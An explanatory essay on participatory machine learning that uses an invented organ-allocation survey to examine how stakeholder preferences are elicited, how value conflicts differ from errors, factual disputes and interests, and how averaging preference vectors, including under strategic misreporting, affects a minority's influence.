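# Combining stakeholders' preferences when their values conflict

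## Participatory machine learning and the kinds of disagreement it meets

Participatory machine learning means building or governing a machine-learning system with input from its stakeholders, who include anyone who uses the system, runs it or is affected by its decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, describe the approach as a family of methods for making such decisions more democratic. They connect its appeal to documented bias in deployed algorithms, which left developers with the question of whose values a system should follow when stakeholders disagree.

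In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They trace participatory machine learning to traditions as different as design workshops and citizens' deliberation. Another of these traditions, social choice theory, studies how to combine many individuals' preferences mathematically into a collective one. It fits most easily into a machine-learning pipeline because its output is already a formula. The usual process has five steps: choose the participants, elicit their preferences, fit a model to the answers, aggregate, and decide new cases with the result.

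In an invented case, a transplant service with too few organs asks 100 stakeholders (patients, relatives, surgeons, nurses and donors' families) whether organ allocation should give priority to expected life-years, meaning the extra years of life a transplant should bring, or to waiting time. Seventy choose life-years and thirty choose waiting time.

The choice of participants has already shaped that result. Delgado and colleagues found that project owners often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each would play and whether the group had to reach consensus. If the service had asked only people who had spent years on dialysis, the split might well have been reversed.

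Preference elicitation, the second step, usually means asking people to choose between two options. For example, patient A might gain 12 life-years and have waited 1 year, while patient B might gain 6 and have waited 5. Enough such choices reveal a preference ranking, which is a person's ordering of the options from best to worst. A researcher then fits a model that gives each option a utility, a number that is higher for options the person prefers. The common model multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the products, and the list of weights is the person's preference vector. A typical member of the seventy might have a weight of 1 per life-year and 0.5 per year of waiting, so that A scores 12.5 and B scores 8.5. A typical member of the thirty might have the reverse weights, so that A scores 7 and B scores 8. Both people care about life-years and waiting time, but the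 first treats a year of waiting as worth half a life-year, while the second treats it as worth two.

An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average of everyone's weights, turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, choice or objective. The last step applies the outcome, sometimes for a long while, to patients whom no participant ever considered. In one project that Delgado and colleagues heard about, a stakeholder trained a model of their own preferences, which would then vote on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if those preferences changed.

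As real examples, Feffer and colleagues cite a project that used participants' judgments to break ties in a kidney exchange and another that consulted people on how to allocate supplies for COVID-19 triage.

### One split, four explanations

Nothing in a count of 70 to 30 tells the transplant service why people disagree, and at least four explanations fit it.

Some disagreement is only error. Suppose that all 100 stakeholders favour life-years over waiting time, but 60 of them are tired or in a hurry and click at random. The 40 careful ones choose life-years and the other 60 split evenly, so the tally is 70 to 30 even though nobody believes that waiting time should come first.

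Or suppose that everyone answers carefully and wants the organs to produce as many years of life as possible, but thirty of them think that forecasts of life-years are close to worthless and that a long wait is a better sign that a patient will soon die without a transplant. They choose waiting time as a means to an end they share with the other seventy. Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and those are technical. Good data on the forecasts could, in principle, settle this dispute.

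Conflicting interests can also produce the same split of thirty to seventy. Suppose the thirty have been on the list for years, or have a relative who has, while the seventy joined recently or would do well on a forecast. Each group backs the rule that favors them, though the two might agree, if pressed, about which rule is fairer.

Finally, the thirty may believe that a person's place in the queue gives them a claim to the next organ even if someone else has a better prognosis, while the seventy believe that an organ should go where it adds the most life. The two groups can disagree in this way even when they know the same medical facts and have nothing personal to gain.

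If only one of these causes were at work, the service could identify it by asking follow-up questions. It could repeat the original question, supply agreed facts about forecasts and survival, or ask about a rule for a distant region where no respondent has a stake. The table shows how the thirty respondents who chose waiting time would then respond.

| Cause of the split | Same question again | Agreed facts supplied | Rule for a distant region |
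|---|---|---|---|
| Error or inattention | About 15 switch, and about 15 others replace them | The same turnover | The same turnover |
| Beliefs about facts | They stay | Most switch | They stay |
| Interests | They stay | They stay | Many switch |
| Values | They stay | They stay | They stay |

The bottom row is a genuine value conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if everyone had the same facts and reported their views without error, because they rank what matters differently. The definition includes this difference in ranking because a clash of interests can also persist under those conditions. For example, two patients who want the same organ are in conflict even if they share all their values.

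### Why the test is hard to run

The table lists no distinctive sign of a value conflict. A value conflict is the disagreement that remains when nothing else has changed people's minds, and a survey can rule out only the explanations someone thought to check. Real groups also mix the four causes, often within one person. For example, a patient who has waited five years stands to gain from the queue and may also sincerely believe in it.

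*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) lists possible reasons for a person's choice between options: a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to steer the system's future behaviour. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so it does little to show which reason applies. Asking more questions of the same kind would identify people who click at random, because their answers are inconsistent, but people who answer strategically can be as consistent as those who answer from conviction.

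Carelessness is the easiest of the four to detect. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on disagreement among annotators of training data, points to control items, which are questions whose answer no reasonable person could dispute. In the organ survey, a control item might pair a patient who would gain more years and has waited longer with one who would gain fewer and has waited less. Half of the 60 random clickers would get it wrong, and five such items would leave only about two of them undetected. However, careful people with false beliefs would pass every time, as would self-interested people.

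The older way of checking quality, measuring how far annotators agree, does damage because it treats distance from the majority as a defect. It would remove the thirty whatever their reasons. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. They add that an annotator whose judgments are far from the average may belong to the affected community and know more about the case than the others. A project also cannot infer annotators' values from their demographic groups alone. In Fleisig and colleagues' earlier work on hate speech, race helped predict disagreement, but gender and education did not. Annotators' opinions on whether toxic content online is a problem helped a great deal.

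Facts and values are also hard to separate. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that same description. They were less willing to say that someone had broken the rule than to say that the relevant features were present. The facts were identical, but the second question carried a consequence for somebody. Something similar would happen with "shared facts" about organs. A person who has spent five years on dialysis knows what the wait is like. If the seventy came to know it too and changed their minds, the dispute was partly factual, but no briefing sheet can fully convey that experience. The test therefore depends on a condition that nobody can fully bring about, so in practice people can only be more or less confident that a conflict is "genuine".

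### Plural values and the missing common scale

Value pluralism offers one explanation for why people can still disagree when they agree on the facts. It holds that there are several ultimate values, with no single value beneath them all. Berlin set it against an old assumption in Western thought, that the ends of all rational beings fit into one harmonious pattern and every conflict comes from a failure of reason. The magazine Persuasion quotes the conclusion of his lecture, which describes a world of "choices between ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", where achieving some must mean sacrificing others. Removing a minority's answers from a dataset as noise comes close to the assumption Berlin was attacking, though few of the people who do it would describe it that way.

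The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) stresses that pluralism does not make every value system as good as any other. Pluralism is also a claim about values, unlike the 70/30 split, which is a fact about people. One surgeon can value both life-years and waiting time, and two people who each believe in a single ultimate value can still disagree about which value it is.

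Incommensurability is the more pressing idea for anyone who fits weights to choices. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) finds six uses of the word, including Berlin's (values that cannot all be fully realised together), and recommends keeping it for values that cannot both be measured on the same cardinal scale. A cardinal scale has units, as a yardstick or a thermometer does. The weights in the organ example presuppose such a scale, because they make a year of waiting worth a fixed number of life-years, such as 0.5 or 2. If the values are incommensurable, no such number is correct, and the fitted weight only summarises how somebody chose.

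A good fit would not settle the matter either. Suppose a stakeholder puts waiting time before life-years, so that no gain in life-years, however large, could justify passing over the patient who has waited longer. If waiting is counted in whole years and no patient can gain more than 40 life-years, a model with a weight of 41 per year of waiting and 1 per life-year reproduces all of the stakeholder's choices. But those weights imply that 41 life-years would make up for one year of waiting, which the stakeholder rejects.

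Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that incommensurable options can still be comparable. Two items are incomparable only if no comparative relation (better, worse, equally good) holds between them in the respect that matters. Justice and mercy may share no unit, for example, yet justice may do more than mercy to secure a legitimate state. Similarly, a stakeholder can rank the two allocation rules without having a rate of exchange in mind. This weakens part of Spizzirri's argument from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function that records only order needs a complete ranking but no common unit, so the missing unit does not by itself rule one out.

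Sometimes stakeholders also seem unable to rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. The same test applies to allocating organs. If a stakeholder cannot choose between A and B, and still cannot after A's expected gain rises by a month, the stakeholder was not simply indifferent. A survey that forces a choice records a preference anyway. Philosophers dispute what this test shows. Some think the options are comparable but we do not know how they compare, and others think "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Chang argues that besides being better, worse or equal, options can be "on a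 par", which would still leave room for a rational choice.

Monists deny the starting point because they hold that there is only one ultimate value. On their view, a choice between life-years and waiting time is a choice between amounts of the same thing, and values can always be traded off. Waiting might matter only because of the fear and decline it brings, and life-years only because of the well-being they contain. The organ dispute would then be a disagreement about quantities and belong in the second row of the table. Blum notes that monism predominated through most of the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders now. Critics object that if there were only one value, the better option ought to lack nothing that the worse one offers, yet passing over someone who has waited five years seems to leave something owed to them and so a reason for regret. Thomas Hurka, a defender of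 monism, replies that giving ten units of pleasure to one person and none to another leaves something to regret even when pleasure is the only value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that this regret is not moral by the monist's own standard, since only the total counts.

A blunter version of the reply correctly points out that the service will trade the values off whatever philosophers decide, because each organ goes to somebody. Even a system that keeps its objectives separate must eventually settle on one policy, and Spizzirri sees only three ways to do it: an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break, or a human judgment each time. But having to choose does not show that a correct rate of exchange exists. And even if a monist were right about the nature of value, that would not settle how much to count the view of thirty people who reject the proposed rate.

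Feffer and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that elicitation had received considerable attention in participatory machine learning, but that "few papers address cases in which stakeholders hold genuinely conflicting values". They also warned that better mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired kind of outcome, would not be a panacea. The question at each step, from elicitation onwards, is whether they were right and whether such rules can settle a conflict of values or only expose it.

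## How stakeholders' preferences are elicited

Later steps can account for a conflict of values only if the questions reveal it. A person's choices between pairs of options are rarely perfectly consistent, because even someone who nearly always favours the patient who would gain more years of life will sometimes pick the one who has waited longer. A researcher therefore needs a model that allows for exceptions.

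### Fitting weights to choices

A random-utility model supposes that people compare the utilities of two options, but that a random disturbance sometimes tips the choice the other way. In the standard version, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers patient A to patient B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of giving the organ to each patient. If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. When the utilities come from weighted features, as in the organ example, an equivalent form is easier to fit:

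$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = w_L(L_A - L_B) + w_W(W_A - W_B)$$

Here $L$ is expected life-years, $W$ is years of waiting, and $w_L$ and $w_W$ are the unknown weights.

Suppose one stakeholder compares patient A (12 life-years, 1 year of waiting) with patient B (6 and 5) ten times and picks A eight times. The odds are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so $6w_L - 4w_W = 1.39$. She also compares patient C (8 and 1) with patient D (6 and 5) ten times and picks each five times, so $2w_L - 4w_W = 0$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $w_L = 0.35$, and then $w_W = 0.17$. A year of waiting is worth half a life-year to her, as it is to a typical member of the seventy. The size of the weights also matters, because larger weights mean more consistent choices. With dozens of different questions, no weights will match every answer exactly, so a computer searches for the weights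 that make the recorded answers most probable.

The formula does not distinguish between respondents. If the service asks each of its 100 stakeholders once to choose between A and B, and 70 pick A, the left-hand side is 0.85. It would also be 0.85 if one person picked A on 70 occasions out of 100. A single model fitted to the pooled answers therefore treats the disagreement of the other 30 stakeholders as one person's random errors. Pooling is safe only for a group that already agrees. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of kidney allocation, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by fitting separate weights for each participant, but they had to ask each person hundreds of questions.

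### Choosing the next question

Active elicitation aims to learn a person's preferences from fewer comparisons. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which a person answers a comparison, and a program refits its model and uses all the answers so far to pick the next comparison. One variant picks the pair of options that the current model scores as closest to a tie. A Bayesian variant keeps a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have and picks the pair whose answer should narrow that distribution most. The result is a utility function for that one person. The approach assumes that the person's preferences are stable and have roughly the form the researcher chose, and that the answers contain little noise.

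Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose true weights they knew to test what happens when those assumptions fail. When simulated people considering ten features switched to new weights partway through, neither active method beat random questions, and random questions sometimes did better, because the program still relied on answers that reflected the old weights. In another simulation, each person drew fresh weights around a central value before every question, and active questioning lost nearly all its advantage. This simulation also describes a survey that puts each question to a different member of a group whose members weigh things differently. Active questioning should therefore help little when a project treats such a group as one respondent.

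In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested an active elicitation method on people, using the question of how hospitals should allocate critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The options were 25 policies that scored patients by age and days spent waiting. The researchers simulated each policy on British data from April to July 2020 and described its results with 16 numbers, including the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

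Their program keeps every set of weights that fits a person's answers so far, with some allowance for inconsistency, and recommends the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{u}\ u \cdot x$$

where $x$ is a policy's list of figures and $u$ is any of the remaining sets of weights. In the organ example, suppose that the answers so far show only that a stakeholder values a year of waiting at somewhere between 0.5 and 2 life-years. Patient A then scores between 12.5 and 14, and patient B between 8.5 and 16. The program would recommend A, even though B might turn out to score higher. It chooses the next question by the same cautious standard, looking for the one that most raises the guaranteed score even if the person gives the least helpful answer.

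Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 193 after removing careless or repeated responses. About half of the 193 said they worked in healthcare. Each participant answered ten questions that the program chose and ten random ones, in either order, with three puzzles in between to clear the memory. A final question compared the two policies that the program recommended on the strength of each set of answers. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy that came from the program's own questions and 61 the other. (The paper calls this 21% more users, which is the gap in percentage points.)

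The experiment recommended a policy to each participant separately and did not combine their preferences. The paper gives the participants' variety as the reason, since 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. A hospital, however, can run only one policy at a time. The results are good evidence that well-chosen questions help to find a policy that one person likes, but they don't show how to resolve the conflict between a person who wants the most survivors and a person who wants equal access.

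### Eliciting a measure of fairness

Two of the 16 figures in the COVID-19 study were fairness metrics, which summarise how equally a system treats different groups. They measured differences between age groups in survival and access to beds. Participants never saw these two figures, but the program could still infer how much weight each person gave them.

Some researchers use people's choices to infer which fairness metric they prefer. Keswani and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which Srivastava, Heidari and Krause showed people pairs of algorithmic predictions and identified the mathematical notion of fairness that best matched their choices. A transplant service could ask stakeholders to choose between a system that gives older and younger patients the same chance of an organ and one that gives them the same chance of surviving the year, then select the metric from the researchers' list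 that best fits their choices. If the service finds a metric for each stakeholder, conflicts show up as different metrics. If it finds one metric for everybody's pooled choices, it assumes a shared idea of fairness, and the best fit may be a compromise that no stakeholder holds.

### Adding people's reasons

None of these methods collects people's reasons for their choices. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) combines choices with written reasons. The data come from an energy consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, where 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators labelled the values in each explanation, and the researchers used the five most frequent, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. The method produces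 a ranking of the five values for each participant.

The calculation starts from a table that links policies to the values they serve. A value's score is the total number of points a participant gave to the policies linked to it. The calculation then uses the participant's reasons to correct the table. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the life-years rule and 40 to the waiting-time rule, and the table links fairness to both rules but saving life only to the first. Fairness scores 100 and saving life scores 60. But her comment on the life-years rule mentions only saving life, so one of the corrections deletes the link between that rule and fairness in her copy of the table. Fairness then scores 40 and ranks below saving life.

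Liscio and colleagues give participants' reasons priority over their choices, citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Correcting mismatches between choices and reasons brought the estimated rankings closer to human evaluators' judgments. The researchers also proposed that the system first return to the participants with the largest mismatches to check whether it had interpreted their comments correctly, but this did no better than similar strategies for choosing whom to ask.

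People may invent reasons after choosing, and the paper acknowledges the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation. But written reasons can still distinguish causes of disagreement that choices alone cannot. If one of the thirty writes that survival forecasts are worthless, the service has found a dispute about facts. The method also models each participant separately, but every model starts with the same table, which links a value to a policy if at least 20 explanations from the whole group did so. If a participant understands a policy differently but gives no reasons, their model keeps the group's interpretation.

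### Asking the same question again

Nearly all elicitation projects ask each question once, assuming that people would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two kidney patients. They repeated six of the choices in every session, changing the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repetition harder to notice. They designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people.

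In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants gave enough answers to analyse. They almost never wavered on the easy choices. On the divisive ones, an average of 12% to 14% of a person's answers went against their usual choice. (The abstract gives a wider range, 10% to 18%, across both studies.) Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six. Haste does not seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. People were least consistent where their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they waver over close calls.

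At these rates, the organ survey still has a minority, but a smaller one than the tally shows. Suppose each of the 100 stakeholders chooses once between patients A and B, with a 13% chance of not giving their usual answer, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. Then about 77 would usually choose A and 23 would usually choose B. Ten of the 30 who chose B would usually choose A, and three of the 70 who chose A would usually choose B. The service cannot tell from one round which ten these are, so anyone it identifies as part of the minority has a one-in-three chance of not belonging to it.

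One of the divisive kidney choices split the participants' answers 53% to 47%, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that so much instability makes it hard to be certain which patient the group favours. Even so, most participants had a preference, and their preferences conflicted. The average participant chose the same patient 86% of the time on that question, far more often than people choosing at random would have.

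Another of their results looks more damaging. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. By this measure, people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. The two figures are close partly because each same-person model used a single session of about 60 answers, while the comparison between people used all of each person's sessions. Even models of a simulated chooser who followed a fixed rule agreed with one another only 89% of the time.

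The finding also affects how to interpret the variety of answers in the COVID-19 study. If two people had identical preferences but each had a 13% chance of answering any given question against them, they would give the same ten answers only about 8% of the time. The 128 unique sequences of answers could therefore come from far fewer than 128 different sets of values.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 American adults ten scenarios in which an AI assistant had to favour one of two values. In one, a user with few savings wants to resign after a bad day at work. The assistant can either write the letter at once, out of respect for the user's autonomy, or first talk through the consequences, which the researchers class as helpfulness. Everyone saw each scenario twice in one sitting, which left less time for moods to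 change, with the options in reversed order. The share who switched ranged from 11.5% for the resignation letter to 26.7% for a scenario that set honesty against equity in a student's paper on racial achievement gaps. These rates are close to those for kidneys, since a person who departs from their usual answer 13% of the time will, when asked the same question twice, give two different answers about 23% of the time.

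Mitic and colleagues interpret a switch as a sign that someone is nearly indifferent between the two values. People spent an average of nine seconds longer on the scenarios where they switched, which supports this interpretation over the simpler explanation that they were careless. A project could use the same technique to find out whether the people who disagree about a case hold firm views or could go either way.

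The technique misses many people who have no settled view, though, because someone who picks at random will give the same answer twice half the time. If everyone who switched on honesty and equity was picking at random, then an equal number of random choosers went unnoticed, and about 53% of the sample had no settled view. Mitic and colleagues discard the switched answers and keep the consistent ones, so they would still count the unnoticed half as people with a preference.

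### How questions lose or invent a conflict

Long pauses and switched answers do not prove indifference either, because a person who finds honesty and equity incomparable would also hesitate and might also switch. Slightly improving one option could have helped tell the two states apart, but neither repetition study did this, and both forced participants to choose.

Johnston and colleagues let people answer that they were indifferent, and participants did so for 9% of the questions. But their program treats this answer as meaning that the two policies have nearly equal utility, and it rules out weights that would make them clearly unequal. A stakeholder who meant "I cannot compare these" would therefore be recorded as having given a precise rate of exchange. Liscio and colleagues accept that some people may find values incomparable, but they assume a complete ranking because incomplete ones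 are hard to combine fairly. The data from Mitic and colleagues suggest that this is a strong assumption. Among the 504 people who answered all ten scenarios consistently, only 22.6% made choices that fit any single ranking of the five values, compared with 11.7% for random choices. The other people's choices contained a cycle, such as safety over autonomy, autonomy over equity and equity over safety. These people were not necessarily confused, since each pair of values was presented in a different scenario.

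Forced choice can make stakeholders appear to disagree when they don't. If all 100 stakeholders found patients A and B incomparable, a survey with only two buttons would still split them, perhaps 70 to 30 because of some detail in the wording. Forced choice can also hide a real conflict, for example when a stakeholder who refuses to trade waiting time against other factors is recorded as giving each year of waiting a weight of 41.

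The designers' choice of features has similar effects. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues described patients by life-years gained, elderly dependants, years of waiting, expected working hours and obesity. Participants had no way to show that they thought past organ donors deserved priority. Someone who thought working hours should never count could only ignore them, and would get the same weight of roughly zero as someone who thought them legitimate but unimportant. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who relied on features missing from the program's list, the fitted models became less accurate with each missing feature.

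Missing features can make a factual dispute look like one about values. Suppose two stakeholders both want the organ to go to the sickest patient, but the profiles do not mention sickness. One takes a long wait as a sign of it, and the other takes a large expected gain in life-years as a sign that the patient is in danger without a transplant. They pick different patients, and the fitted weights make it look as if one values waiting time and the other values life-years. Johnston and colleagues suggest letting stakeholders choose the features first. That would help, but a group divided over whether working hours may count at all would then disagree about which features to include.

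### Options missing from the menu

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe a case in which the problem was the options people had to rank. From 2011, families in San Francisco could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm placed children according to these rankings as far as space allowed. If a school had too many applicants, the algorithm gave priority to groups such as younger siblings of current pupils and children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, then broke the remaining ties by lottery. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but according to Robertson and Salehi, the system had made segregation worse by 2018, and the school board voted to redesign it.

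Their argument draws on interviews with parents and the district's policy documents, and it starts with where the rankings came from. The algorithm treats families' preferences as already formed, but parents spent many hours on school tours and scattered websites to form them, and relied heavily on other parents. White, well-off parents said that their peers strongly favoured a few "best" schools, which often had more white, well-off pupils. Many parents struggled to make a list, then defended it as the true reflection of their child's interests, which makes compromise harder.

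A ranking also left out much of what families needed. A parent with no car might list a nearby school because no bus went to the better one, and a parent who loved the nearby school could submit the same list. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with protected places for local children, so that pupils would not have to leave their communities for a good education. Parents could not express that demand by ranking the 72 schools. For many parents, the ranking was their only contact with the enrolment system, and only privileged families could leave for private schools.

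Finally, Robertson and Salehi deny that satisfying everyone's preferences would have been best for the group. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained segregated by race and income. Following the economist Zoë Hitzig, they argue that efficient matching depends on a particular view of justice, in which everyone should have an equal opportunity to apply. The district, by contrast, had sought equal access and diverse classrooms for over forty years.

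A defender of preference-based assignment would point out that most American districts assign children by address, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools, and a family's only way out is to move house. Ranking schools lets families apply elsewhere and leaves the judgment to people who know the child. The algorithm cannot build schools or run buses, and any other way of assigning places would have been limited to the same 72 schools. Officials could also use priorities to help disadvantaged children, and most of those eligible for the neighbourhood priority got their first choice. Robertson and Salehi themselves accept that preferences are a useful signal, especially among people with similar power and resources.

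This defence works if the rankings are used only to fill seats in existing schools, but not if officials take them as a record of what families want from the school system. Many of the children who got their first choice through the neighbourhood priority still enrolled in under-served schools, because they could not or did not want to attend a better school across the city. The rankings would have made these families look satisfied and hidden the Council's disagreement with the district. The rankings did show intense competition for a few schools, which looks like a conflict between families but would ease if there were more good schools.

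Robertson and Salehi propose letting families instead weight features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, have a say in the order of the priority groups, and deliberate in public about both. They recognise that the list of features would also need public discussion, since somebody has to decide what goes on it.

The organ survey could go wrong in the same way because it offered only two rules. Suppose that 20 of the 30 people who chose waiting time would prefer to put the sickest patient first, and chose waiting time as the closest option. The service would then count 30 supporters of waiting time when there are only 10, and would prepare to settle a conflict that most of the minority does not have.

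## What happens when conflicting preferences are averaged

Once a project has a preference vector for each stakeholder, the simplest way to combine them is to average them. The best-known proposal for averaging grew out of the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. A session consists of 13 dilemmas with two outcomes each. For example, the car might either hit a barrier and kill its passengers or swerve and kill people on a crossing. The outcomes differ in who would die (20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete and a dog), whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

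The site's creators wanted to learn how people judge such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used its data to automate the decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They fitted 23 weights for each person, then averaged the weights across everyone. A car facing a dilemma would use the averaged weights to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score. The averaging is done in advance because an emergency leaves no time to count a million votes. They meant the method as a last resort, for cases that neither engineering nor the law had settled.

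In the organ example, each vector gives the weight on a life-year, then the weight on a year of waiting. Averaging 70 vectors of (1, 0.5) and 30 of (0.5, 1) gives (0.85, 0.65), so a year of waiting counts for about 0.76 life-years. Patient A (12 life-years, 1 year of waiting) still beats patient B (6 and 5), by 10.85 to 8.35. But if A stood to gain only 9 life-years, B would narrowly get the organ, by 8.35 to 8.30, although the majority would still choose A. The minority therefore wins some cases, which makes the average look like a compromise.

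Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once preferences have been averaged, almost any reasonable voting rule will pick the option with the highest average score. This happens because their average, like a model fitted to pooled answers, treats disagreement as random error, which leaves the voting rule no opposed groups to choose between. They also expect averaging to cancel much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers. It probably does, but it also cancels opposing views that people hold with conviction.

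Their test of the summary has a similar limitation. They sampled votes from the individual models and compared the summary's choices with those of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many other options it beats across all voters' rankings. With two options, the two methods agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases. A Borda count between two options is just a majority vote, so the test measured how well the average reproduces the majority's choice and could not show whether a minority's preference ever prevails.

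### The minority's share when everyone is honest

Feffer and colleagues worked out how often it does. They reduced the population to two groups, a majority and a minority with share $\alpha$. Everyone in a group has the same vector, and every vector has length 1, so the two groups' vectors differ only in direction. The options are spread symmetrically around zero, so the difference between two randomly drawn options is equally likely to point in any direction.

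Only that difference matters to a choice, because a person prefers the first option whenever the difference points less than 90 degrees away from their vector. Each vector therefore cuts the possible differences into two halves. If the vectors of two groups are an angle $\varphi$ apart, so are their dividing lines, and the groups disagree about differences that fall in the two wedges between the lines. The wedges take up $2\varphi$ of a full circle of $2\pi$, so the probability that the groups agree is

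$$\frac{\pi - \varphi}{\pi}$$

Groups 90 degrees apart agree on half of all cases, and groups 150 degrees apart agree on one in six. The formula holds for any number of features, since two vectors always lie in a common plane.

The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it goes against the majority it sides with the minority. This gives the minority's share of the disputed cases, meaning choices between two options on which the groups disagree:

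$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

When a 30% minority's preferences are at 90 degrees to the majority's, the average has a component of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's. It therefore points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's direction (the arctangent of 0.3/0.7), which is 25.8% of the angle between the two groups. The table gives the results for 10,000 decisions at three angles.

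| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases | 30% of those cases | Cases the minority wins | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1,667 | 500 | 493 | 29.6% |
| 90° | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,289 | 25.8% |
| 150° | 8,333 | 2,500 | 1,045 | 12.5% |

At 30 degrees, the minority loses almost nothing from averaging. As the angle increases from 90 to 150 degrees, the number of disputes rises by two thirds, but the number the minority wins falls.

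This happens because averaging moves along a straight line, while agreement depends on an angle. If both vectors start at the same point, their average lies on the line between their tips, 30% of the way from the majority's to the minority's. The middle of that line is closer to the starting point than its ends are, so a step near the middle changes the direction more than an equal step near an end. The first 30% of the line therefore covers less than 30% of the angle. When the groups are nearly opposite, the line passes very close to the starting point, and almost all the turning happens around the halfway mark, beyond the 30% point where the average lies. When they are exactly opposite, the minority's vector shortens the majority's from 0.7 to 0.4 without changing its direction, so the minority gains nothing.

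In the organ example, the groups are only 36.9 degrees apart, and the minority's share is 29.4%. Averaging works as people hope when disagreement is this mild.

### What happens when groups misreport

So far we have assumed that everyone reports their true weights. Feffer and colleagues then treat the survey as a game in which each group may report any weight vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector.

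Suppose that the seventy are honest and the thirty know it. Picture the majority's contribution as an arrow of length 0.7, with the minority's arrow of length 0.3 attached to its tip and free to swing around. The average points from the start of the long arrow to the end of the short one. That end can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 0.3, and the average turns furthest when it just touches the circle. There it meets the short arrow at a right angle, so the greatest possible turn is

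$$\arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) = \arcsin\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right) \approx 25.4^\circ$$

If the thirty report their weights honestly, they turn the average by 10.8 degrees. Their best dishonest report turns it by 25.4 degrees, which raises their share of the disputed cases from 29% to 69%. To do this, they have to report weights of about −0.79 per life-year and 0.62 per year of waiting, as though a longer life expectancy should count against a patient.

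The majority of seventy can undo this because its arrow is longer. The minority can push the average sideways by at most 0.3. The majority can cancel that push by tilting its own report the other way, and still have enough length left to move the average forward along its true vector. If the majority can see the minority's report, it can therefore always restore its own vector exactly.

A pure equilibrium is a pair of reports, chosen without randomising, from which neither group would gain by changing its own. The majority can always choose a report that makes the average equal its true vector, so it would change any report that produced a different average. At a pure equilibrium, the average is therefore the majority's true vector, and the majority wins every disputed case. In the organ example, the thirty report −0.45 per life-year and 0.89 per year of waiting, while the seventy report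 1.00 and 0.02. The average is (0.57, 0.28), which makes a year of waiting worth half a life-year, as the seventy believe. Both groups have misstated their values, and the outcome is the same as if only the seventy had been asked.

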